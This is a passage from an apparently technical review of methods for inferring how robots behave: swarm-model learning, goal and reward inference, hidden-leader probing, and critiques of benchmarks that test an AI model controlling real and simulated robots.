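The experiment with real robots also depended on being able to reset them. Watching a swarm after it has gathered adds little information about how it gathers, so every e-puck ran a program that made it spread out for eight seconds before each trial. An unfamiliar swarm might not have such a program.

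### Using the classifiers to find faulty robots

A classifier that can recognize a fake might also recognize a real robot that has developed a fault. To test this, Li and colleagues used 14,641 models, covering 11 settings for each of the four wheel speeds. To reduce false alarms, they counted a robot as abnormal only if the classifier labeled it fake in all ten trials. They measured accuracy as the average of the success rates on models and on real robots.

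After the first few generations, the classifier with the highest training score judged only 62 to 80 percent of these cases correctly. Yet almost every population contained another classifier that exceeded 95 percent by the end. The training score is misleading because most of the models are by then close to the real rule. Classifiers therefore score well by spotting small deviations from the rule, and such a classifier may miss a robot that behaves very differently. To find the better classifier, the researchers had to run ten trials with each of the 14,641 models.

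Li avoided extra trials for choosing classifiers by taking the ten with the highest training scores and reporting a fault if any of them detected one. This raised accuracy above 95 percent. Using 10 to 25 classifiers worked well, but accuracy fell sharply with 75, presumably because at least one would classify almost any healthy robot as faulty.

An accuracy of 95 percent may be too low for a real swarm, where faults are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy robots, then in a swarm of 100 with one faulty robot it would raise about five false alarms for every fault it caught. The detector also finds only departures from the swarm's usual motion, so it would miss a dangerous rule that all the robots shared.

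Li proves that faults during learning do not change which models and classifiers rank highest, provided that a fault is equally likely in any robot and that classifiers guess at random about a robot that has failed. The second condition seems doubtful for a robot that has stopped moving, which should be easy to recognize.

### Letting the learner control the light

In the swarm experiments, the classifiers only observed. Li's thesis also tests classifiers that control the conditions, in experiments with a single simulated robot that moves along a line and responds to light. The classifier's network has a second output that sets the brightness at the next moment, so it can probe the robot before classifying it.

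The first robot is deterministic, but some of its behavior is hard to trigger. In medium light, its speed depends on the brightness through a constant k. If the light jumps between very bright and very dim and stays at the new level, the speed falls at each step, to 80 percent of its previous value after the first such jump, 40 percent after the second, and 20 percent after the third. Medium light resets the count of jumps. The shortest sequence that reveals all three rates has nine steps, and random light has about a two in a billion chance of producing it from any given starting point.

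The table shows the median errors, relative to the true values, over 100 runs. In the last row, the networks only chose the light sequences, to make a model's speed differ as much as possible from the robot's, and squared error replaced the networks in scoring the models.

| Method | k | First fading rate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, random light | 1.2% | 14.3% | 78,000% | 230,000% |
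| Classifiers that control the light | 0.024% | 0% | 0.025% | 0.15% |
| Squared error, chosen light | 0.00004% | 0.00005% | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

The classifiers succeeded only with control of the light, but squared error gave more accurate estimates of three of the four values. Squared error works here because the model and the robot receive the same light, so a correct model produces the same speed as the robot at every moment. The theorem about swarms does not apply when the learner knows the input and nothing is random.

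The second robot behaves partly at random. It starts at rest, and each moment of bright light gives it a 10 percent chance of starting to move. If the light is still bright at the next moment, the robot stops. The classifiers learned to keep the light bright until the robot moved and then dim it immediately, which kept the robot moving long enough to observe. As with QACE's café robot, a fixed sequence of light levels could not do this reliably.

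In this version, classifiers with random light eventually did about as well, but took longer. Li then added a third state, with a speed of 1.0, that is harder to reach. Classifiers that controlled the light estimated this speed with a mean error of 0.03, compared with 0.23 and 0.47 for two kinds of random light. Minimizing squared error gave estimates that were off by at least 0.96, even with chosen light. These estimates were close to zero, which is near the average speed of a robot that rarely moves, much as the same method had put the wheel speed at −0.54. These results are good evidence that it helps to respond to the subject during a test. But the learner was given the connections between the states and had to find only the speeds and probabilities.

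### What the learner must already know

Turing Learning needs a replica that could pass for a real member of the swarm, and building one requires good knowledge of the robots' bodies and sensors. Li and colleagues slightly reduced the knowledge required by having the learner also infer the width of the sensor's view, with a mean error of about 11 degrees when the true width was 60 degrees. They also showed that the replicas can be observed in a separate group instead of joining the real swarm. This avoids the risk that a replica with a bad model will disturb the real robots, but it requires a group of replicas or a simulator that reproduces them.

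The method also assumes that all the members follow the same rule. If a swarm contained two types of robot, a model that matched either type might pass as genuine, and the learner could find one rule and miss the other. When the members are identical, tracking just one of them saves a lot of work. In swarms of 1 to 100 robots, Li found no significant difference in accuracy between tracking one robot and tracking all of them. Larger swarms gave better results, probably because their members interact more.

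The rules in the swarm experiments have no memory, so the current sensor reading alone determines the wheel speeds. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the four numbers with a neural network that could have used memory, and it still learned the right speeds with reasonable accuracy. This shows that the learner does not need to know the form of a simple rule, but it leaves open whether the learner could recover a rule that needs memory, because the real robots had no such rule.

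### What newer imitation methods remove

Several recent methods don't need a physical replica. In *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems*, Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024) used 200 to 500 recordings of the positions of three simulated drones and nearby objects to imitate the drones. They trained the imitators in a simulator, using neural networks to compare the imitators' distances from everything around them with those in the recordings. The method requires a simulator, but not access to the original controller or a formula for the rule. It still gives every drone the same policy.

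Squared error can also work once the learner has recovered the hidden input. In *Collective Behavior Clone with Visual Attention via Neural Interaction Graph Prediction*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) first infer which neighbors each robot is responding to at each moment, then train a network with squared error to predict the robot's velocity from those neighbors' positions and velocities. If the inferred neighbors are correct, the model receives roughly the same input as the robot it imitates, so its predictions should be much less biased toward the average. They checked the inferred neighbors on simulated swarms of three to nine robots, where they knew the true connections, and ran the method on physical robots that rely on cameras and do not communicate.

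*Swarm Imitation Learning From Observations* (Hussein, Petraki and Abbass, 2025) presents a method for imitating a swarm without a record of what each robot's controller commanded. The method estimates those commands from changes in the swarm's state. On four tasks, including flocking and herding, it performed about as well as methods that were given the commands. It also worked when the imitating swarm was a different size from the original.

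Other work drops the assumption of identical members. Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-type heterogeneous interacting particle systems*, use recorded paths to infer which members interact with which, what laws they follow and which hidden type each belongs to. Their method is guaranteed to find the right types only if those types differ enough. Lee and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *SIGMAS*, separate swarms that overlap in space by comparing how each member interacts with the others. Both methods would help with a mixed swarm, but the researchers tested them on synthetic data. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) uses the flight paths of real pigeons to estimate the trade-offs that follower birds make, with no replica bird in the flock.

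Most of these methods are designed to reproduce a behavior, and a good imitation may follow a different rule from the original. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) had a person demonstrate six tasks by directing simulated robots. They then trained policies to imitate the demonstrations and ran most of these policies on three physical TurtleBot 4 robots. The network that evaluated the imitations received features of the whole swarm, such as its average speed and how closely the robots were grouped. The policies failed at two tasks. In foraging, the robots wandered at random, and when the demonstration showed a steady speed of 0.1 meters per second, they alternated between stopping and moving.

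On another task, driving at full speed, the imitators scored higher than the person's demonstrations. The robots in the demonstrations drove straight until they met an obstacle and then turned on the spot, while the imitators steered in curves and avoided stopping. This is an improvement if the goal is a fast swarm, but using the imitators to predict what the original robots do at a wall would give the wrong answer.

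## Inferring goals, team tasks and hidden leaders

A learner can copy how a robot moves without knowing its goal, but knowing the goal helps predict what the robot will do when conditions change. If someone shuts the kitchen door, a floor cleaner on its way to mop the kitchen will probably look for another way in, while one that is only passing the kitchen on the way to its dock will continue as before. An owner who knows the goal can predict this without having seen the robot meet a closed door.

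### Updating a belief about two goals

Suppose the cleaner reaches a junction in the hallway, and the owner considers two goals equally likely, mopping the kitchen and returning to the dock. The owner expects a robot bound for the kitchen to turn left 80 percent of the time. A robot bound for the dock can get there either way, and turns left 30 percent of the time. The robot turns left, and Bayes' rule gives

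P(kitchen | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

Suppose that before the robot arrives, the owner opens a door on the right that leads straight to the dock and moves a chair that was in the way to the kitchen. A robot going to the kitchen would then turn left 90 percent of the time, and one going to the dock only 10 percent. After a left turn, the belief that the robot is going to the kitchen now rises to 0.9. Without these changes, the owner would need to see left turns at three junctions like the original one to become that sure. Active probing like this can make an observation more informative. Averaged over both possible turns, watching the robot at the rearranged junction removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.19 at the original.

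The update is only as good as the likelihoods, which come from a model of how the robot pursues each goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a common choice, the Boltzmann-rational policy:

P(a | s) = exp(β A(s, a)) / Σ exp(β A(s, a′))

A(s, a) is zero for the best action in state s and negative for worse ones, and the sum runs over all available actions. β sets how reliably the robot picks good actions. If one of two routes is worse by one unit, a robot with β = 1 takes the better route 73 percent of the time, and a robot with β = 3 takes it 95 percent of the time. An owner who doesn't know β therefore can't tell how much weight to give a single turn.

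### Steering someone toward a revealing choice

A learner that shares a space with its subject can create such junctions by its own movements. In *Inferring Adversarial Intent with Automated Exploratory Behaviors*, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute describes a project in which a robot would act to affect another agent's behavior, as "a form of automatic hypothesis testing" about that agent's intent. In earlier work on active goal recognition, the observer typically intervened only to tell the goals apart. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot that also carries out its own task. Its intended subject was a human, played by a program in the simulations and by one of the researchers in the physical trials.

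The robot starts with a list of candidate goals and a policy bank for each, which is a set of ways a person might pursue that goal. To find how likely an action is under a goal, the robot averages over the policies in that goal's bank. It then looks for critical decision points, states in which different goals call for different next actions. Ghose and colleagues measure this with

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

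where π_i is the averaged distribution over next actions for goal i in state s, D is a distance between distributions, and the sum runs over all pairs of goals. A state counts as a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold. With the total variation distance that PCML uses, the original hallway junction scores 0.5 and the rearranged one 0.8.

On each turn, the robot looks a few moves ahead, alternating its own possible actions with the person's likely replies. It scores each future for progress on the task and for how revealing the resulting state would be, takes the first step toward the best one, and plans again after the person responds. (As printed, the general algorithm treats disagreement between the goals as a cost to minimize, which would steer the robot away from revealing states. The surrounding text makes clear that Ghose and colleagues intended the opposite.)

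In the cooking task, the robot and the person take turns preparing one of 30 recipes that only the person knows. If the recipe could be oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for both, and leaves the person to fetch salt or sugar. The recipes take 18.7 steps on average, and the table shows how many extra steps the pair needed in simulation.

| How the robot chose its actions | Average number of extra steps |
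|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues' full method | 0.7 |
| Seeking the largest change in its own belief | 7.0 |
| Seeking critical decision points but ignoring past actions | 9.5 |
| Helping with the recipe that seemed most likely | 11.0 |

With the full method, the robot usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe, earlier than with the other methods. It is less clear whether this was because it looked for revealing states. Ghose and colleagues also tested each of the score's two parts alone. With only the part that favored generic actions, such as fetching a spoon, the robot predicted the recipe well but wasted steps. With only the part meant to seek information, it wasted fewer steps but predicted the recipe poorly. This may be because neither cook could wait or repeat an action, so every generic action the robot took left the person with fewer ways to avoid a revealing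 one. A subject that can wait is harder to force into a revealing action.

The hide-and-seek task is closer to probing an unfamiliar robot, because the hider isn't trying to reveal its goal. Both players drive TurtleBot3 robots and see only what is in front of them. The seeker lets the hider see it, and the hider flees toward a critical decision point. The seeker then moves out of view, and the hider resumes its original route, which reveals where it was going. In physical trials with six hider strategies and five attempts at each, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 more steps, and chasing the hider whenever it was visible took 24 more.

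### What carries over to an unfamiliar robot

The principle applies directly to robots, since Bayes' rule does not require a human subject and a program already controlled the hider in the simulated games. A robot may even be easier to study than a person if the learner can reset it and repeat the test.

The policy bank is harder to replace. Ghose and colleagues built theirs from known recipes and from recorded runs of hiding strategies they had programmed. The owner of an unfamiliar robot could list some goals and have a planning program work out routes to each one, using a model of the robot's capabilities like those Verma and colleagues learn. But the program would produce efficient routes, which the robot may not take.

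The true goal may also be missing from the list, just as the true model could be missing from the rug owner's. In Ghose and colleagues' tests, the human always pursued a goal in the bank, but an owner can't be sure of that. An action that is improbable under every goal on the list is a warning sign, and it makes the denominator in Bayes' rule small. Suppose the robot turns around and goes back the way it came, which the owner had given a probability of 2 percent under both goals. The owner's belief stays the same, but the owner has good reason to doubt the list.

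Ghose and colleagues also assume that the subject never makes a mistake or changes its goal partway through. A robot that stops mopping to recharge changes its goal in this way several times a week.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Without a list of goals, the learner has to consider everything the robot might be trying to achieve. Researchers usually describe the robot's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step. For example, "reach the kitchen" becomes a reward for arriving there. The robot tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the robot's behavior.

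In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and the set turned out to be large. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

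(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under action a, P_π is the same table for the actions that the policy picks, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of every state. The inequality therefore means that no other action would lead to better states on average.

If R is zero everywhere, the inequality holds for any behavior, because every action earns the same reward. If R satisfies it, so does twice R, and the sum of any two solutions is another solution. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives the learner a single answer, but the robot's designers may not have used a reward function of that kind.

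Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In one example, γ = 0.9 and a robot is in a hall, with a doorway between it and the kitchen.

| Step | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 4.5 |
| Doorway to kitchen | 10 | 5 |
| Doorway back to hall | 0 | −5 |

Going through the doorway to the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under A and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under B, and going to the doorway and back is worth 0 under both, so the 4.5 that B gives for reaching the doorway doesn't mean the robot likes doorways. B comes from A by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is 5 for the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Along any route, the added amounts cancel except for a term that depends only on where the robot starts. A and B therefore lead to the same optimal behavior in every house, and an owner can use either to predict the robot.

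Other ambiguity is harmless until something changes. Suppose a robot drops its tray half the time when it crosses a doorsill. One reward function gives 10 for arriving with the tray upright and −10 for dropping it, and another gives 0 for both. Both give the crossing an average reward of 0, so they produce the same behavior. If a new gripper then cuts the rate of drops to 10 percent, the average rises to 8 under the first function and stays at 0 under the second. A robot with the first function will then go out of its way to carry trays across doorsills, and an observer could not have predicted this from its earlier behavior.

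Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever the chances of different outcomes have changed, for any average reward one chooses, some reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly will assign that average in the new conditions. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, as they do for the tray. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that a learner that only has to imitate the robot in its present surroundings can use any reward function that fits, but a learner that has to predict the robot's behavior in a changed environment may need the specific one.

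### Changing the surroundings

If an agent's behavior in one environment fits several reward functions, the learner can try another environment. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and choose, among the shortest paths to x, those that pass through y. The learner moves some walls, and the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead.

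That choice also sets a lower limit on the value of y relative to x. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, going to y makes sense only if y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of x's value (ignoring anything the agent collects on the way). The earlier maze, where the agent preferred x, sets an upper limit.

Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because further experiments can remove it. They call the rest representational. For example, no experiment can show whether a robot's rewards are measured in dollars or cents, because the unit doesn't affect what the robot does.

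They also work out how few experiments a learner would need if it could rearrange the environment in any way at all. It first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. For every other state s, it then offers a choice between staying in s and taking a gamble, with a probability α of landing in the worst state and 1 − α of landing in the best. Halving the range for α after each choice soon brings it close to the point where the agent is indifferent, at which

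R(s) = α R_min + (1 − α) R_max

The learner can run these tests for all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 50 experiments would be enough for a million states and a precision of one part in a thousand. However, in each experiment the learner has to see what the agent would choose in every state. The experiments also need random transitions that real houses don't have, such as a door that leads to the kitchen 70 percent of the time and to the bottom of the stairs otherwise.

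An owner can change a robot's environment by shutting doors and moving furniture. When a learner has a limited set of environments to choose from, Amin and Singh propose picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does in it. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested this on grids of 100 squares where the learner could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

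An observer can also watch several robots with the same goal in different environments, instead of moving one robot between environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing several agents that share a reward function, but whose actions have different effects, reveals that function up to a constant. In the same setting, observing one agent in one environment is not enough, though observing one that adapts as its environment changes might be. Owners of the same model of floor cleaner could therefore pool what they see in their different homes. This would fail for a robot like the Nori A3, which learns from its owner, because two A3s may no longer have the same goals.

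### Assuming how the robot errs

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume more about the robot's planner. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. They prove that for any policy of this kind, and any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both:

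f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and λ is the size of the bonus. A long enough recording determines the term with λ but does not constrain v. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the learner must find 400 rewards. It observes only 300 independent probabilities, because the four in each state must add up to 1, so it is 100 short. A second environment supplies another 300. If the two environments differ enough, only a constant added to all the rewards remains unknown. The same is true if the learner sees the agent act with two different discount factors γ.

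An agent that sometimes chooses badly can reveal more about its preferences than one that always chooses well. A robot that always takes the better of two routes shows which one it prefers, but not by how much. If it takes the better route 80 percent of the time, and the learner knows how its choices depend on value, the frequency also reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people teach a reward function by comparing pairs of robot behaviors. With unlimited data, answers with the right kind of random error reveal more than perfectly consistent ones.

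This approach works only if its assumption about errors is correct. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known. Many robots also run software that always picks the action with the highest score. A floor cleaner's wheels may slip at random, but the slipping reveals nothing about its preferences.

### When the planner is unknown too

A cleaner that always steers around the rug could want the rug dry and be good at getting what it wants, which is the natural interpretation, or it could want the rug wet and be consistently terrible at getting it wet. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this precise by treating a planner p as a function that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The learner sees π and has to infer both p and R. This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any R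 there is a planner that produces π, such as one that ignores its rewards and always follows π.

Observing the robot in more environments does not help unless the learner assumes that it behaves optimally in all of them. Amin and Singh's maze experiments work because they rely on this assumption. Without it, the learner cannot distinguish a robot that is terrible at wetting rugs from one that wants them dry, because both avoid rugs in every house.

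Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation for this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this approach fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Given any planner and reward function, a few more characters of code can reverse the sign of the rewards and make the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it is given. The new description is almost as short as the original and produces the same behavior. Several of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as a robot that wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these because it has to specify when and how the agent goes wrong.

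They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation. They were writing about human preferences, and human biases are harder to pin down than most robots' planners. A fixed routine may even be the correct explanation of a floor cleaner's behavior.

Their learner sees only what the agent does, but an owner can often also give a robot a task and watch how well the robot carries it out. If a robot reliably brings the cup it was told to bring, its planner does not always pick the worst action, and the owner can use this to interpret what the robot does when nobody has given it a task. This assumes that the robot adopts the tasks people give it and plans in the same way for any other goal it has. That seems reasonable for an ordinary home robot, but it would be a poor assumption for a robot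 built to conceal what it was doing.

### Separating a team's task from its traffic rules

In a team, even a robot's direction of travel can mislead an observer about its goal, because the robot may be swerving to avoid a teammate. In *System Identification and Control of Multiagent Systems Through Interactions*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Grover (2023) addresses how to separate goal-directed motion from collision avoidance. Grover models each agent as repeatedly solving a small optimization problem that balances moving toward its goal against avoiding collisions. The observer infers the task and constraints from the resulting motion.

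A simplified version shows what the observer needs. Suppose a robot wants to drive at 0.5 meters per second, but limits its speed toward a teammate to

speed ≤ k (distance − m)

where m is its safety margin and k is how aggressively it closes the gap. In open space it drives at 0.5 meters per second, which reveals the speed it wants but nothing about k or m. When it is 0.7 meters behind a stationary teammate and moving at 0.2 meters per second, the limit determines its speed. The observer can now tell that k(0.7 − m) = 0.2, but many pairs of k and m satisfy this. At 0.6 meters the speed falls to 0.1, and the two equations together give k = 1 and m = 0.5 meters. An observer who had only ever seen the robot in traffic would know k and m but not how fast it wants to go.

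Identifying a model like this therefore requires recordings of the team in both free and constrained motion. Grover derives identifiability conditions for the thesis's own model and describes them as necessary conditions that guarantee correct inference. But a necessary condition can only rule out cases where inference must fail, and a guarantee requires a sufficient condition. If Grover's conditions are only necessary, the inferred safety margins could be wrong even when the conditions are met.

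Grover tested the estimators on recorded pedestrians, learning each person's desired velocity, aggressiveness, and the margins they kept from walls, obstacles and other people. These parameters would help predict whether a robot will give way in a corridor. However, they describe a task only as movement toward something, so they would not distinguish a team delivering parcels from one inspecting the building along the same route.

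The thesis also covers robots that influence a group from outside, like sheepdogs keeping a flock out of a protected zone. A learner could use the same kind of influence to probe a team. If the team always keeps its distance in open space, the learner could drive a robot gently toward one member to find where that member's safety margin begins.

In *Inferring Swarm Models Using a Single Monitoring Robot*, Ruangdech, Homer and Hauert (2019) have one robot infiltrate the swarm and constantly measure the distance to its nearest neighbor. The robot uses these distances to estimate the repulsion radius, the range within which members move away from one another. Unlike Turing Learning, which relied on an overhead camera to track the robots, this method needs no outside equipment. However, it works only for one specific model of how members interact, and the learner has to know in advance that the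 swarm follows that model.

### Finding a swarm's hidden leader

In some swarms, only the leader knows the destination, and the other members follow. An operator then has to direct only one robot, but an adversary who can identify that robot could disable the whole swarm. In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025) study how an outside robot, the prober, can find the leader by moving among the members and disturbing them. They suggest using such a prober to train swarms to hide their leaders better.

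In their simulated swarm, members turn to match their neighbors' headings, stay near the group, and avoid collisions. The leader heads for the goal while staying close to the others, and it pulls on every follower regardless of distance. The prober pushes away any robot within a certain range, and it pushes the leader as hard as a follower. It sees where the robots are and how the swarm as a whole moves, but not which robots influence which.

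Bachoumas and Artemiadis trained the prober by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The main part of the reward is

N Q_L − 1

where N is the number of robots in the swarm and Q_L is a measure, between 0 and 1, of how much of the prober's contact so far has been with the leader. With 15 robots, this is 0 if the prober spreads its contact evenly and 14 if Q_L reaches 1. A smaller term penalizes distance from the leader. To compute either one, the training program must know which robot is the leader, which is easy in a simulator.

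The prober therefore learns to spend its time near the leader, rather than testing hypotheses as the rug owner did. A separate program then infers which robot is the leader from where the prober has spent its time. That program applies Bayes' rule, starting with equal probabilities for all the robots, and its likelihoods come from simulated runs in which the leader was known.

After training on swarms of 15 robots, the prober identified the leader in 75.8 percent of 1,000 simulated swarms of 19. When the researchers also raised the swarm's top speed from 0.3 to 0.5 meters per second, accuracy fell to 70.7 percent. Random guessing would be right about 5 percent of the time. The prober also tended to report lower confidence when it was wrong.

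Bachoumas and Artemiadis then ran the prober, without retraining, against seven wheeled robots on a floor about five meters across. In one run, it first met a follower, then moved into the middle of the group and had identified the leader by 100 seconds. In another, the researchers removed two followers from its observations after 131 seconds. The probability it assigned to the true leader fell from 93 to 40.7 percent, then recovered. They describe individual physical runs but give no overall success rate.

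The results show that the prober can find the leader in larger, faster and physical swarms that follow the rules it trained on, but not that it could do so in an unfamiliar kind of swarm. Its training reward depended on whether it was near the leader, so it could learn any pattern that distinguishes the leader in this particular simulator. One such pattern may be that the leader stays near the middle of the group. A prober that relied on this would approach a follower in a swarm whose leader travels at the edge. Retraining it in the same way on that swarm would require already knowing which robot is the leader.

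Bachoumas and Artemiadis compared their neural network with three others, but not with an observer that only watches the swarm. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the accuracy comes from disturbing the swarm, which is the main argument for using a prober.

The program also has to name a leader even if there isn't one, because it assigns probabilities only to members of the swarm. In a leaderless group like the e-pucks that Li and colleagues studied, it would still favor whichever robot the prober happened to meet most. A learner probing an unknown swarm would need to include "no leader" among its hypotheses and run a test that could distinguish it from the others. For example, it could push one robot off course at a time and measure how far the others turn to follow.

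## What tests of robots run by general-purpose AI models measure and miss

Bachoumas and Artemiadis trained their prober to uncover one hidden fact about a swarm. People who test robots run by general-purpose AI models usually want to compare the models instead, so they give each one the same list of tasks and report the share it completes. Even if that score is accurate, an owner may learn little from it about when a particular robot will fail.

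### GPT-6 Astra on twelve benchmarks

For *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the Chinese AI company SenseTime and its partners tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks covering robot arms, humanoids, mobile robots and hands with many joints. Where a benchmark came with recordings of successful attempts, Astra studied them beforehand and wrote itself a package of notes and code. The team then froze the package, and Astra started every test episode in a fresh session with only that package. (In Artificial Analysis's AA-Robotics-Sim, a model also keeps only the files it writes, but it learns from its own practice.) The team scored Astra at each benchmark's usual step limit and, on all but one benchmark, at up to ten times that limit.

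With the higher limit, Astra succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks, and on the LIBERO family of tabletop tasks. On RoboDojo, a harder tabletop benchmark, it reached 81.9 percent. The team also tried other ways of connecting Astra to RoboDojo's robots, and the success rate varied widely.

| How Astra controlled the robot on RoboDojo | Step limit | Success rate |
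|---|---|---|
| By setting joint angles | Usual | 9.7% |
| By setting positions for the hand | Usual | 15.6% |
| With its notes from the recordings | Usual | 29.7% |
| With its notes and a specialized robot policy | Usual | 54.2% |
| With its notes | Ten times the usual | 81.9% |

In the fourth setup, a policy called π0.5 proposed movements, and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them. On its own, π0.5 succeeded 6.9 percent of the time. The combination used more than seven times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) as the second setup. All five rows describe the same model, so each figure measures Astra together with a set of commands, some notes and a limit on retries, rather than Astra's own ability at tabletop tasks.

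The scores also don't account for computing time. RoboDojo's usual limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing in each episode while the simulation was paused. With the higher limit, the average episode took more than three hours. Even on LIBERO-Long++, where Astra succeeded over 97 percent of the time at the usual limit, an episode took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which the team prices at roughly one dollar.

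Extra steps helped because Astra often noticed that a grasp had failed and tried again. With more steps, it succeeded in about three-quarters of the RoboDojo episodes that it had not finished within the usual limit. Extra steps helped much less on LHPR-VLN, a benchmark of long trips with several destinations, where Astra could lose track of its route. They also could not undo mistakes such as one in a pouring task, where a cup tipped over early and the liquid ran across the table.

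### Eleven failed attempts to insert a plug

The SenseTime team then had Astra control eight kinds of real robot, this time without recordings to study. A person wrote down the information it needed about each robot, such as joint limits and camera positions, and in some cases where to grip an object. Most attempts had a 60-minute limit, and an operator held an emergency stop. A person judged success from the result, not from Astra's account of it.

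| Task | Robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Several | 17 of 18 |
| Turning, approaching and stopping | Unitree G1 humanoid | 3 of 3 |
| Folding cloth | Franka 3 arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | Wheeled robot with an arm | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | Three different robots | 0 of 11 |

Astra is clearly much worse at inserting a plug than at moving rigid objects, but the last row does not establish that it can never insert one. A robot that succeeded on 24 percent of attempts would still fail eleven times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

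The gap between 95 percent and zero may not be due only to the move from simulation to reality, because the team changed several other things at the same time. The real tasks were different, Astra had no recordings, and it could not keep trying for three hours. Recordings alone had raised its success rate on four SIMPLE tasks from 70.8 to 90.8 percent. Two of the eleven plug attempts ended because the arm registered a collision and stopped, and Astra had no way to undo the stop.

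Astra has had trouble with connectors in simulation too. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a news report on the simulated arena RoboColiseum, describes an attempt to charge a phone in which Astra grasped the connector but never lined it up with the port. In the same arena, it fitted a round block into a hole, a task that requires the right position but not, as with a connector, turning the object to the right angle. This is only one example, but it suggests that the difficulty with connectors doesn't come only from working with real hardware.

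Camera views also affected Astra's results. When it tried to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, the wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the opening, then put the flower in. On a third robot, which had many-jointed hands, Astra failed all three grasps. After a person wrote out a set of grips for it, Astra succeeded three times out of three. A new owner of that robot without the written grips should expect results closer to the first three attempts.

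These attempts took place in October 2026 or earlier, and the best scores have risen quickly since. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, two general-purpose language models led the company's index in late November. In three months, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best policy completed at least 80 percent of the time had risen from 25 to 43 percent. On precision tasks, the leader's odds had risen 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. But the index compares policies with an older one, π0, so a large rise in those odds does not show how often the leader could insert a plug. Finding that out would require repeating the eleven attempts with a newer model.

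### What a check of the final state overlooks

A benchmark also needs a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Many use a list of statements that must be true, much like the goals in the planning methods of Verma and colleagues. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives an example from the household benchmark BEHAVIOR-1K, where bacon counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold. A robot can therefore pass even if it burns the bacon or leaves the stove on. A rule can also be too strict. In one benchmark, the robot is told to put three condiments in a box, but it fails if the soy sauce and vinegar are not upright, which the instructions never mention.

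The SenseTime team built a simulated apartment to see what such rules miss. Time keeps running there while Astra thinks. Astra opened the refrigerator to put away the milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. A check of only the final state would have missed this because the door was closed by then. PCML compares only the states before and after each attempt, so it would have missed it too if the door had opened and closed within a single capability.

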